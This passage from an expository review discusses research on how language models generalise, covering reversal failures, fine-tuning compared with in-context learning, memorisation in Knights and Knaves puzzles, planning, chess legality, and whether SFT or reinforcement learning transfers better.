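A reversed question can test either of two abilities. Suppose the training text states that Adam is the father of Ben. To answer "Who is the son of Adam?", the model must know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the names stay in the trained order, Adam and then Ben. "Who is the father of Ben?" keeps the trained relation word, but the model must recall Adam when given Ben, which reverses the trained order.

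In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. The text included inverse pairs, such as father and son, and symmetric relations, such as friend. They tested whether a model had learned how these words work by giving it a fact about new people and having it complete the converse, for example "Adam is the father of Ben. Ben is the son of".

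The models learned this abruptly as the number of training examples grew. Each example was a network of seven facts, written out as ten differently worded paragraphs. With 2,000 examples, a 12-layer model scored close to 0%. With 10,000, it scored 95% on inverse relations and 97% on symmetric ones. Varied wording mattered as much as quantity. With 10,000 examples but only one paragraph for each, the scores were 14% and 19%.

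The researchers then further trained GPT-2 small, a pretrained OpenAI model, on the same kind of text. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Training examples | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse relations | 6 | 20 | 35 | 38 | 99 |
| Symmetric relations | 8 | 23 | 37 | 38 | 99 |

A harder rule, that the father of someone's father is their grandfather, took more data to learn. A model trained from scratch had near-zero accuracy with 50,000 examples and 47.6% accuracy with 100,000.

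GPT-2 seemed to be learning these rules slowly and badly with 20,000 or 30,000 examples, but more of the same data raised its score to almost 100%. The researchers tried no size between 30,000 and 50,000 and ran most experiments only once, so we don't know how sudden the change is. They also acknowledge a possible shortcut. The prompt contains only two names, so the model may only need to copy the right one. The test is in-domain in the sense of Hüyük and colleagues, because the training data demonstrated each of these rules and new people are only new contexts.

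Word order was a separate problem. Accuracy was far lower when a question required the names in the reverse of their trained order, and it was about equally low for inverse and symmetric relations. A symmetric relation such as "friend" has no inverse word to learn, so failure to learn one can't explain the low accuracy there. When the training text gave facts about people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost disappeared, but the model then had no need to reverse anything. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reversal failures come mainly from word order, not from failing to understand the relation. They didn't test the effect of word order on the pretrained model.

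Other training methods can also fix failures on reversed questions by giving the model practice in the missing direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each training sentence and had models fill them in. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from around zero to 86% for one model and 45% for another. When the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, accuracy was 0%. The researchers' inspection of the models' internals suggests that even the improved models store the two directions separately.

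### A body of knowledge in nonsense words

Real knowledge is more connected than a list of celebrities. For example, someone who has forgotten that eagles are birds might infer it from their wings. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, therefore built a larger body of facts from the properties and relations of 110 real categories of animals and objects.

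The researchers replaced every noun, verb and adjective with an invented word of four or five letters. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and "warm-blooded" became "rony". The facts kept a realistic structure, but a model couldn't use what it had learned about dogs in pretraining to answer questions about gruds. They wrote the facts up as 2,200 short encyclopedia-style documents, with some questions and answers included, and tested four kinds of generalisation.

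| Test | What the training documents state | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Gruds are a type of abmes | The same fact in other words |
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony |
| Category holdout | Only one fact about gruds, that they are abmes | Everything that gruds inherit from abmes |

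The last two tests can involve the same inference, but in the category holdout the documents contain no other facts about gruds that might help a model guess the answer. The wrong options were also hard to eliminate. If the correct answer was "gruds are rony", a wrong option might be "gruds are zept" if the documents described some other animal as zept.

The researchers mainly compared two ways of giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same information. They either fine-tuned it on the documents and then asked the questions without the documents in the prompt, or left its weights unchanged and included the documents in the prompt.

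When the prompt contained Berglund and colleagues' whole celebrity dataset, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. This is a much better control than a prompt with a single fact, because the model must find the right person among many. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, although random choice among the four names would have scored 25%. Whatever the question, it always preferred names that had followed a description in training. The test therefore measured both which names the model tended to produce and what it had learned about them.

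On the nonsense encyclopedia, putting documents in the prompt again worked better overall than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because related facts supported them, as knowing that eagles have wings helps connect eagles with birds. The prompt was clearly better on reversals and syllogisms, but hardly better on category holdouts, which were difficult with either method. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, so it may have lacked some of the necessary facts.

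Fine-tuning also did better than chance on a separate set of 69 simple syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word associations can produce some of the right answers. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without following the logic. The same association leads to an invalid conclusion if "some" replaces "all".

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

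If a model can draw an inference from facts in its prompt, it can write that inference down before fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model do this in two ways. They gave it one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals. They also gave it the whole training set, picked out one document, and asked what followed from that document combined with the others. They then fine-tuned on the original documents and the generated text together.

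This raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions to about the level of the prompt condition. On the encyclopedia, it improved fine-tuning in general, even on simple rephrasings, and often did better than putting the documents in the prompt.

This method is useful for expanding what a model knows. Its results are harder to interpret as evidence of transfer, because the added text may contain the inference that the test requires. For example, a model trained on "abmes include gruds" no longer needs to reverse a fact to answer the question.

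Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on two separate sets of nonsense facts but added inferences for only one of them. On the other set, the model did no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. It had learned the added inferences as more facts, without getting better at drawing inferences from stored facts in general.

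### What the comparison with the prompt shows

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) explain the logic of the comparison with four questions. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Plato taught Aristotle.

| | Fact in the prompt | Fact only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction: whom did Plato teach? | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reversed: who taught Aristotle? | Succeeds | Usually fails |

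A model has stored a fact if it can answer a question in the same direction as the training text without the fact in the prompt. If it can also answer the reversed question when the prompt includes the fact, it can make the inference. A model that passes both tests but fails the reversed question without the fact in the prompt probably has trouble accessing the stored fact.

They confirmed this pattern in a model trained from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts. The training data also contained the reversed form of all but 200 of them. Despite seeing 19,800 examples of reversal, the model scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. It did well when the researchers put the relevant training document in the prompt along with some irrelevant ones, but this depended on the model having learned to use its prompt. When no training document contained a fact in both directions, accuracy with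 the relevant document in the prompt was only about 12%.

The conclusion is more secure in this experiment than in the celebrity experiments because the same model answered all four kinds of question. In the celebrity experiments, the model that read the facts in its prompt had not been fine-tuned. Those results show that the original model could make the inference, but they don't show whether fine-tuning damaged that ability.

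Gemini did poorly on category holdouts even with documents in its prompt, so trouble accessing the information can't fully explain its failure after fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues' small models sometimes had the opposite problem. With 2,000 training examples, they could answer "Who is the son of Adam?" from stored facts more than 95% of the time, but they scored near zero on questions about new people described in the prompt. They may have recalled the name that had followed Adam's. With 200,000 examples, accuracy on stored facts was below 5%, probably because there were too many names to memorise, while accuracy on new people was high. A model can therefore learn a rule but lack access to the facts, or answer correctly from stored facts without learning the rule.

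Putting the material in the prompt does not always work better than fine-tuning. On some of the encyclopedia tests, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models strings of symbols generated by an artificial grammar and tested whether they could tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better when the test used the same grammar as the examples, and the two methods did equally well when it used a different one. The prompt may lose its advantage here because the task requires learning a pattern across many examples rather than looking up a single fact.

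Lampinen and colleagues found something similar when they taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but fine-tuning kept improving as the number grew. Gemini did about as well on new combinations of familiar operations as on new examples of the trained combinations. So fine-tuning on a procedure can transfer well, at least to recombinations of its parts.

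The causal transfer tests supply the facts in the prompt. Since the candy questions include all the rules and amounts, failure to recall a stored fact can't explain Phi-3 mini's mistakes on them. The reversal curse is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason from stated rules. A perfect score on the candy puzzle also wouldn't show that the model could use the same rules from memory.

### Combining a new fact with an old one

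Some questions combine a newly taught fact with one the model already knew. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught facts such as a person's new citizenship to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The models then had to name, for example, the head of state of that person's country, without writing out any steps.

The models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time and knew the second fact, such as the country's head of state, in 86% to 91% of cases. If knowing both facts were enough, they should have answered roughly 83% to 91% of the combined questions correctly, but they answered only about 30% correctly. On the same questions with the original facts from pretraining, they scored 51% to 54%. So the models were already unreliable at combining two facts silently, and teaching one of the facts by fine-tuning made them worse. Shi traces the additional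 loss to the way fine-tuning stores the new fact. Changing the training to target only this storage, with no two-step questions, raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%.

Fine-tuned models can sometimes combine many training statements without help. In one type of test, the training data describes where an unnamed city lies relative to other cities, and the model must then name it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the results of such tests can change from one pretraining checkpoint to another, so success or failure at a single checkpoint may be weak evidence about the method.

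### Letting the model reason before it answers

Reinforcement learning may also help models use stored facts. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) built tests that separate recalling a fact from using it. In one example document, a marine biologist is born in 1962 and becomes director of an institute in 2008. A recall question asks for his nationality, while an inference question asks how old he was when he became director (46). Hou and colleagues report that adding reinforcement learning after SFT substantially improved answers to inference questions but made little difference to simple recall. The reinforcement learning stage also used practice questions that combined several facts from the same documents, so some of the gain may come from those questions rather than from reinforcement learning.

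Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason in writing about facts it had stored. They first fine-tuned it on their two sets of nonsense facts. Then, using questions about the first set only, they showed it a few examples of useful reasoning and rewarded correct answers. On syllogisms from that set, the model did about as well as when it had all the documents in its prompt. It performed similarly on the second set, even though it had never practised reasoning about those facts. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning didn't produce this transfer. The second set was structured much like the first, with different names and some different properties, so the transfer was to fairly similar material.

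Writing out the steps lets the model bring stored facts into its context. For example, it can write that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, then conclude from its own text that gruds are rony. This helps less with a pure reversal, where no chain of facts leads from the description to the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out that written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model can retrieve a fact in reverse.

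The reasoning model partly worked around the problem on the invented celebrities. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, it named an architect, a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer and more than a dozen other people, recalled what each had done, and rejected them until it found a match. It always recalled the description from the name, as in Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but it had to supply the names itself. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question, although Chaudhry and colleagues had also trained the model to produce names from the list without any description. The reasoning model did better, but its accuracy on a single attempt was still low, and well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. Sometimes it never named the right person, and sometimes it recalled incorrectly what the people it named had done.

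## Altered versions of problems the model was trained on

A model that has seen a problem in training may have memorized the answer. One way to check is to alter the problem slightly and see whether accuracy drops. Some edits, such as new names or reordered sentences, keep the same answer, while others change it.

### A puzzle with one word changed

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, give this example:

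- Oliver: "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave."
- Jacob: "I am a knight if and only if Oliver is one."

Jacob in effect claims that he and Oliver are the same kind of person. If Jacob is a knight, the claim is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, the claim is false, so Oliver differs from him and is still a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, and Jacob is a knave.

If the last word of Oliver's statement is changed from "knave" to "knight", Jacob's statement still shows that Oliver is a knight, but Oliver now truthfully says that Jacob is a knight too. The same reasoning solves both versions, and the second is no harder. A model that repeats the stored answer gets Jacob's role wrong and so fails the puzzle, which counts as solved only if every role is right.

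### A score for memorisation

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on puzzles with a fixed number of people, from two to eight. Most training sets had 1,000 puzzles. The researchers trained some versions on the answers alone and others on both the answers and reasoning steps written by a program, which assumes a role for one person at a time and backtracks whenever it reaches a contradiction.

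The researchers then altered the puzzles in six ways. Two changes were logical and gave one person a new statement or put a new claim inside a statement, as in the example. The program searched for altered puzzles with exactly one solution, different from the original. The other four changes were verbal. They gave people unusual names, replaced knights and knaves with pairs such as saints and sinners, reordered the statements, or swapped the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

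The *memorisation score* combines accuracy with the *consistency ratio*, the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

This equals the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles it was trained on and still solves 45 of those after alteration, the consistency ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0.45. A model that solves no puzzles and a model that solves every puzzle in both forms both score 0, so a low score means little unless accuracy is high.

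GPT-4o mini reached nearly 100% accuracy on many of its training sets. On eight-person puzzles it had trained on, its memorisation score was about 50%, meaning that it solved the original but failed the altered version for about half of all these puzzles. Memorisation scores were higher for puzzles with more people, and changing a puzzle's logic hurt performance more than most changes to its wording.

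The verbal results are harder to interpret. A reordered puzzle has the same solution, so a model could pass by recognising the puzzle and repeating the memorised solution. Swapping the roles had the largest effect, reducing accuracy to nearly zero. Llama's memorisation score was about 80%, which implies that it had solved roughly 80% of the same puzzles before the swap. But a model that reasoned well and ignored the new definition of "knight" would also fail. Xie and colleagues treat this change as adversarial and rely mainly on the other changes.

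### Memorisation and transfer rose together

The same models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer people. In a larger experiment, GPT-4o mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Models trained on this larger set reached about 90% on puzzles with four or five people. Llama, trained in the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles. There are roughly 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles of this type, so memorized answers can't explain these results.

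As training went on, the memorisation score rose while the share of solved puzzles that the model failed after alteration fell. Both can happen because the score is that share multiplied by accuracy on the training puzzles, so a model can memorise more and also reason better. As an invented example, suppose a model first solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails four fifths of those after alteration. Its score is 32%, and it solves 8% of the puzzles both times. Later it solves all of them and fails half after alteration. Its score has risen to 50%, but it now solves 50% both times.

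A logically altered puzzle is in effect a new puzzle, so if a model solves 100% of its training puzzles and 50% of new ones, we should expect it to solve about 50% of altered ones. The drop shows that stored answers accounted for the rest of the training score. A model can both memorise training puzzles and reason about new ones, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

Written reasoning steps usually helped further, at least for GPT-4o mini with a large training set. In one odd exception, the model learned the steps on 10,000 eight-person puzzles but did badly on two-person puzzles, sometimes repeating the same assumptions without reaching a conclusion. Llama struggled to learn from the steps at all when trained on 1,000 puzzles or fewer.

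Llama also improved when every training answer was wrong. For each puzzle, the researchers reversed the roles of a random number of people, at least one. They suggest that the model may have learned from the roles that remained correct, since a wrong answer about five people can still be right about four. But if every number from one to five was equally likely, 60% of the roles in five-person answers were wrong on average, so it isn't obvious how the correct ones could have guided the model. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, since Llama started near zero on many puzzles. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all its training answers were wrong, though it did when half or more were right.

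Two later papers support distinguishing memorisation from transfer. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the same memorisation score to compare RLVR with SFT on correct solutions that the model had written itself. SFT raised the score quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. RLVR improved accuracy much more, with little or no increase in the score. After RLVR on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights solved 91% of puzzles with six people, 80% with seven and 67% with eight. It had solved only 1% of the eight-person puzzles before RLVR. Accuracy therefore seems to keep declining with difficulty rather than drop suddenly outside the training range.

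In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) varied memorisation directly. They added some test questions to the training data and varied how much the training objective pressured the model to become confident about its training text. Across six models and five question sets, more pressure raised accuracy on the questions in the training data but left accuracy on the others largely unchanged. So memorisation can increase without more transfer, although the two increased together on the puzzles.

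### Harder problems and rules that survive alteration

A fall in accuracy could also mean that the altered problem is harder or stranger than the original. Xie, Huang and colleagues kept the number of people and the maximum complexity of the statements the same when they made logical changes. They also altered held-out puzzles in the same ways. If greater difficulty or strangeness explained the fall, the changes should hurt success on held-out puzzles about as much as on trained ones. For five- and eight-person puzzles, the models usually kept more of their success on held-out puzzles than on trained ones. For three-person puzzles, there was little difference.

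This control is good but imperfect. A model can solve a held-out puzzle only by working it out or guessing, so the held-out puzzles it solves are probably the easier ones for it. The training puzzles it solves also include hard ones that it remembers. A more direct check would compare accuracy on altered training puzzles with accuracy on fresh puzzles of the same size.

Even when surface changes to the text do cause a drop in performance, the drop may reflect a narrow training set more than a limit of the training method. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models on two decision-making games and traced much of SFT's failure on reworded instructions to training with one fixed prompt. When they varied the training prompts, the models handled new instructions well and did no worse on the original ones.

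A model could also pass an alteration test by using a shortcut. In the puzzle about Oliver and Jacob, it could ignore the logic and give each person the role that Oliver mentions. This gives the right answer to both versions of the puzzle, and also to another alteration in the paper, where Oliver says "If I am a knight, then Jacob is a knight", because both are again knights.

The shortcut fails when the first speaker is a liar. In an example from *Logic-RL*, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Oliver's statement implies that Zoey is a knave, whether he is a knight or a knave. Her claim is therefore false and Oliver is a knight, but the shortcut of copying her claim would label him a knave.

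Altered problems can reveal whether a model has stored answers or depends on wording. But a model can pass these tests by using a relationship-specific rule that is correct for the whole trained task, like the one for Anna and Dave, so detecting such a rule requires a different task.

### Planning in familiar and unfamiliar domains

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. A planning problem describes a starting situation, a goal, the available actions and when each action is possible. For example, a truck can drive only between connected cities. The solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each *domain* has its own actions and rules, which the prompt states in full, as in the candy puzzle.

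The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on 40,000 examples from ten domains, with a fifth of them set aside for validation. The model learned to reproduce plans from a conventional planning program. A checker then tested whether each of the model's plans used only possible actions and reached the goal. On new problems from the ten training domains, 82.9% of the plans were valid, but none were valid on 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

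The researchers also trained three variants:

- **Symbol renaming** replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties with labels such as "a_0" and "o_7", with different replacements for each problem.
- **Compact format** removed the step numbers, brackets and end marker from the plans.
- **Checker reward** started from a model that had briefly trained on the compact format, then used RLVR. A valid plan that reached the goal earned 1 point, one that stopped short of the goal earned 0.1, and one with an impossible action lost 0.1.

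The table shows the percentage of valid plans in four of the ten domains and overall.

| Test | Standard | Renamed | Compact | Checker reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| All ten training domains | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Two unseen domains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

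Belcamino and colleagues conclude from the renaming and compact-format results that the model's competence is closely tied to the surface of the text. The drops in average accuracy suggest this, but most of each drop comes from a single domain. With the Maintenance domain excluded, the standard model averages 81.2% and the renamed one 79.3%. Blocksworld accounts for about four fifths of the drop with the compact format. Accuracy on Blocksworld was also unstable during the standard model's single training run, going from 96% after one pass through the data to 50% after two and 90% after three.

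The renaming test also differs from the puzzle alterations because the researchers renamed the symbols in both training and testing. It therefore shows how well a model can learn without meaningful names, not whether the standard model had come to depend on them. Renaming removed both the ordinary meanings of the words and the use of the same words across problems, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

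The renamed model shows what alteration tests miss. In nine domains, it did almost as well as the standard model using only the structure of each problem, yet it failed completely in the two unseen domains. What it had learned didn't depend much on names in most domains, but it wasn't a general method for planning either.

The checker reward accepted any valid plan, not just the one in the training data, so it tested whether imitation was the problem. It recovered most of the performance lost with the compact format but didn't help in the unseen domains. The training data contained plans with no reasoning steps before them, so we can't infer from this result how RLVR with written reasoning would have transferred.

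A model can also score 0% despite partial success. In the unseen domains, the model mostly wrote plans in the correct format and chose possible actions, but it looped or wandered without reaching the goal. It had apparently learned to apply some unfamiliar rules but not to search for a solution. Before fine-tuning, the model rarely produced plans that earned a reward, so there is little sign that fine-tuning destroyed an existing ability. The experiment used only one small model and two unseen domains.

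Much larger models can plan in the same formal language without special fine-tuning on these domains. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, then replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

| System | Original names | Random strings |
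|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Remembering how to solve familiar domains doesn't seem to explain why Gemini did so well. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, but it solved seven fewer problems in those four, the same drop as in the four it never recognised. It also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, which suggests that renaming makes a problem harder to work through even for a model that can solve it. This extra difficulty may explain part of the drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

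These results rule out the idea that language models in general can't plan, but we can't tell from them how far training in one set of domains transfers to another, because the training data of these large models are unknown.

### Chess positions with less and less prior play

Because the models' training data was unknown, Pleiss and colleagues used their three kinds of chess position, in which previously played games are progressively less helpful. They tested existing models, without fine-tuning them, on 500 positions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves. The GPT figures use moves written as start and target squares, while the other two use standard chess notation.

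| Model | Known openings | Random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Gemini and Claude used their lowest reasoning settings. A limit on response length cut off 40% of Claude's answers for scattered positions. Excluding those answers, Claude's rate was 54.3%.

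The quality of the moves fell too. The researchers used a chess engine to measure how much each move lost in *centipawns*, hundredths of the value of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Gemini lost an average of 14 centipawns per move in known openings, 207 after random moves and 729 with scattered pieces.

Good moves may be harder to find in unusual positions. To allow for this, Pleiss and colleagues left out illegal moves and compared each model's loss with that of a player choosing legal moves at random. In known openings, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as the random player. On scattered positions, neither it nor the older GPT models did better than the random player. The comparison only partly controls for difficulty, and no human players attempted the same positions.

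The researchers put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. They argue that someone who knows the rules might need longer on an unfamiliar board but shouldn't break them more often. However, the player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions and only 0.4% of the openings. A player in check must get out of it, which makes many otherwise normal moves illegal. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on scattered boards were made in positions with check.

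Check explains only part of the pattern. In positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with scattered pieces. But with moderate reasoning, GPT-5's remaining errors mostly involved the demanding rule that a player must get out of check. It made illegal moves in 21.9% of scattered positions with check and only 0.9% of those without it.

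Pleiss and colleagues also suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they remember, because each additional 1,000 tokens brought a smaller relative improvement on unfamiliar positions. This seems too strong, since harder positions would need more tokens even for a player who remembered nothing, and reasoning brought its largest absolute improvement on the scattered boards.

A model trained on chess followed the rules much better. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions, each paired with a move chosen by a chess engine. They first removed every position with certain features, such as three white queens, from the training data. All of the model's moves were legal on familiar test positions, and at least 96% were legal on most of the unfamiliar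 types. On an extreme set with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal.

The model had learned rules that worked far outside its training data, but its strategy depended much more on the kind of position. On puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, it chose the engine's preferred move 67.7% of the time, close to the 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. On the boards crowded with knights, it did so only 2% of the time.

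## Training in one field and testing in others

People who train a model on mathematics often hope that it will also get better at programming or science. Tests in those fields are much further from the training data than the candy puzzle is, and their results are harder to interpret because nobody can say in advance which part of an algebra solution should help with a chemistry question.

Much of the research has become a dispute about training methods. Some researchers argue that SFT mostly makes models memorise, while reinforcement learning teaches them something more general. Others reply that the experiments behind this claim didn't test SFT fairly.

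### A card game with a changed rule

The slogan for this claim comes from the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The paper used a game in which the player must make 24 from the values of four playing cards, using each card exactly once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test. The prompt stated the rule each time.

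Suppose the cards are 4, 5, 7 and a king. The training rule counts the king as 10, so (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 makes 24. The new rule counts it as 13, so the same formula gives 30 and the player needs another one, such as (13 − 5) × (7 − 4). A model that no longer uses the stated rule will fail even if its arithmetic is good.

The researchers first trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights using SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation for each. They also trained it to navigate city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Two further tests changed what the model saw but kept the rules the same. The table shows success rates in percent, except that the second row counts individual steps.

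| Test | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, left and right | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Pictures of cards, new suit colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Street photographs, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every row, though the model still failed 85% of the time on the card game with new values. SFT lowered the navigation score from 80.8% to 1.3%, probably because the model kept answering in compass directions rather than because it forgot how to navigate. The same problem occurred in the knights and knaves puzzle when the two roles swapped meanings. Lin and colleagues traced such failures in their decision-making games to unvarying prompts. They found that SFT could match or beat reinforcement learning in those games once the training data combined varied prompts with written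 reasoning.

Reinforcement learning also depended on the initial SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped it, every run on the card game failed because the model gave rambling answers that the checker could not reward. Training also worked better when the model could revise its answers after feedback from the checker. Accuracy under the new rule rose by about 6 percentage points with up to ten rounds of checking, compared with about 0.5 with one round and the same computing budget.

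Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, saved 1,100 checkpoints of a Llama model during SFT on the same card game. The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, and its accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140. After that it declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. A Qwen model's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 120 of 800.

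Reinforcement learning then restored much of what the Llama model had lost, but it never beat the SFT peak. It also worked only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. Outside that range, the model got too few or too many answers right for the rewards to be informative. Jin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps partly because many hands have several solutions. A checker accepts all of them, while SFT penalizes a correct formula if the training data contain a different one.

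The comparison slightly favors SFT, because the best checkpoint is chosen on the same test used to evaluate the model. Someone who tracked only the in-domain scores would have kept training long after the score on that test peaked.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models. They found that gains in mathematics transferred to other fields more consistently in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained with SFT. Because the published models also differed in many other ways, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems. One was trained with SFT to reproduce correct step-by-step solutions from a larger Qwen model. The other was trained with reinforcement learning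 that rewarded only correct final answers. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Test | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
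| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT on mathematics transferred well to science and planning but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. SFT raised the average of the three reasoning tests other than planning only slightly, from 36.6 to 37.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.2.

The HaluEval figure is harder to believe. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should get about half of them right. A model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring program accepts. That is a fault, but we learn little from it about whether the model can spot invented facts.

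Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides a model's average relative gain in other fields by its average relative gain in mathematics, so a model can score high because it learned little mathematics. They trained another SFT version on shorter solutions without extended reasoning, and its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the reinforcement learning version. Yet the reinforcement learning version scored higher on three of the four tests used for that index.

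### Eight passes instead of one

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model. A single pass through the data reproduced the earlier pattern. Mathematics scores improved a great deal, but LiveCodeBench rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, and IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

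They then trained for eight passes. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition math problems.

| Test | Before | 20 steps | 80 steps (one pass) | 640 steps (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

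Outside mathematics, the scores first fell sharply, then recovered and ended above where they had started. In the run that the paper uses for most of its comparisons, LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3%. (The starting score on GPQA is 44.1% in one of the paper's tables and 41.8% in the others.)

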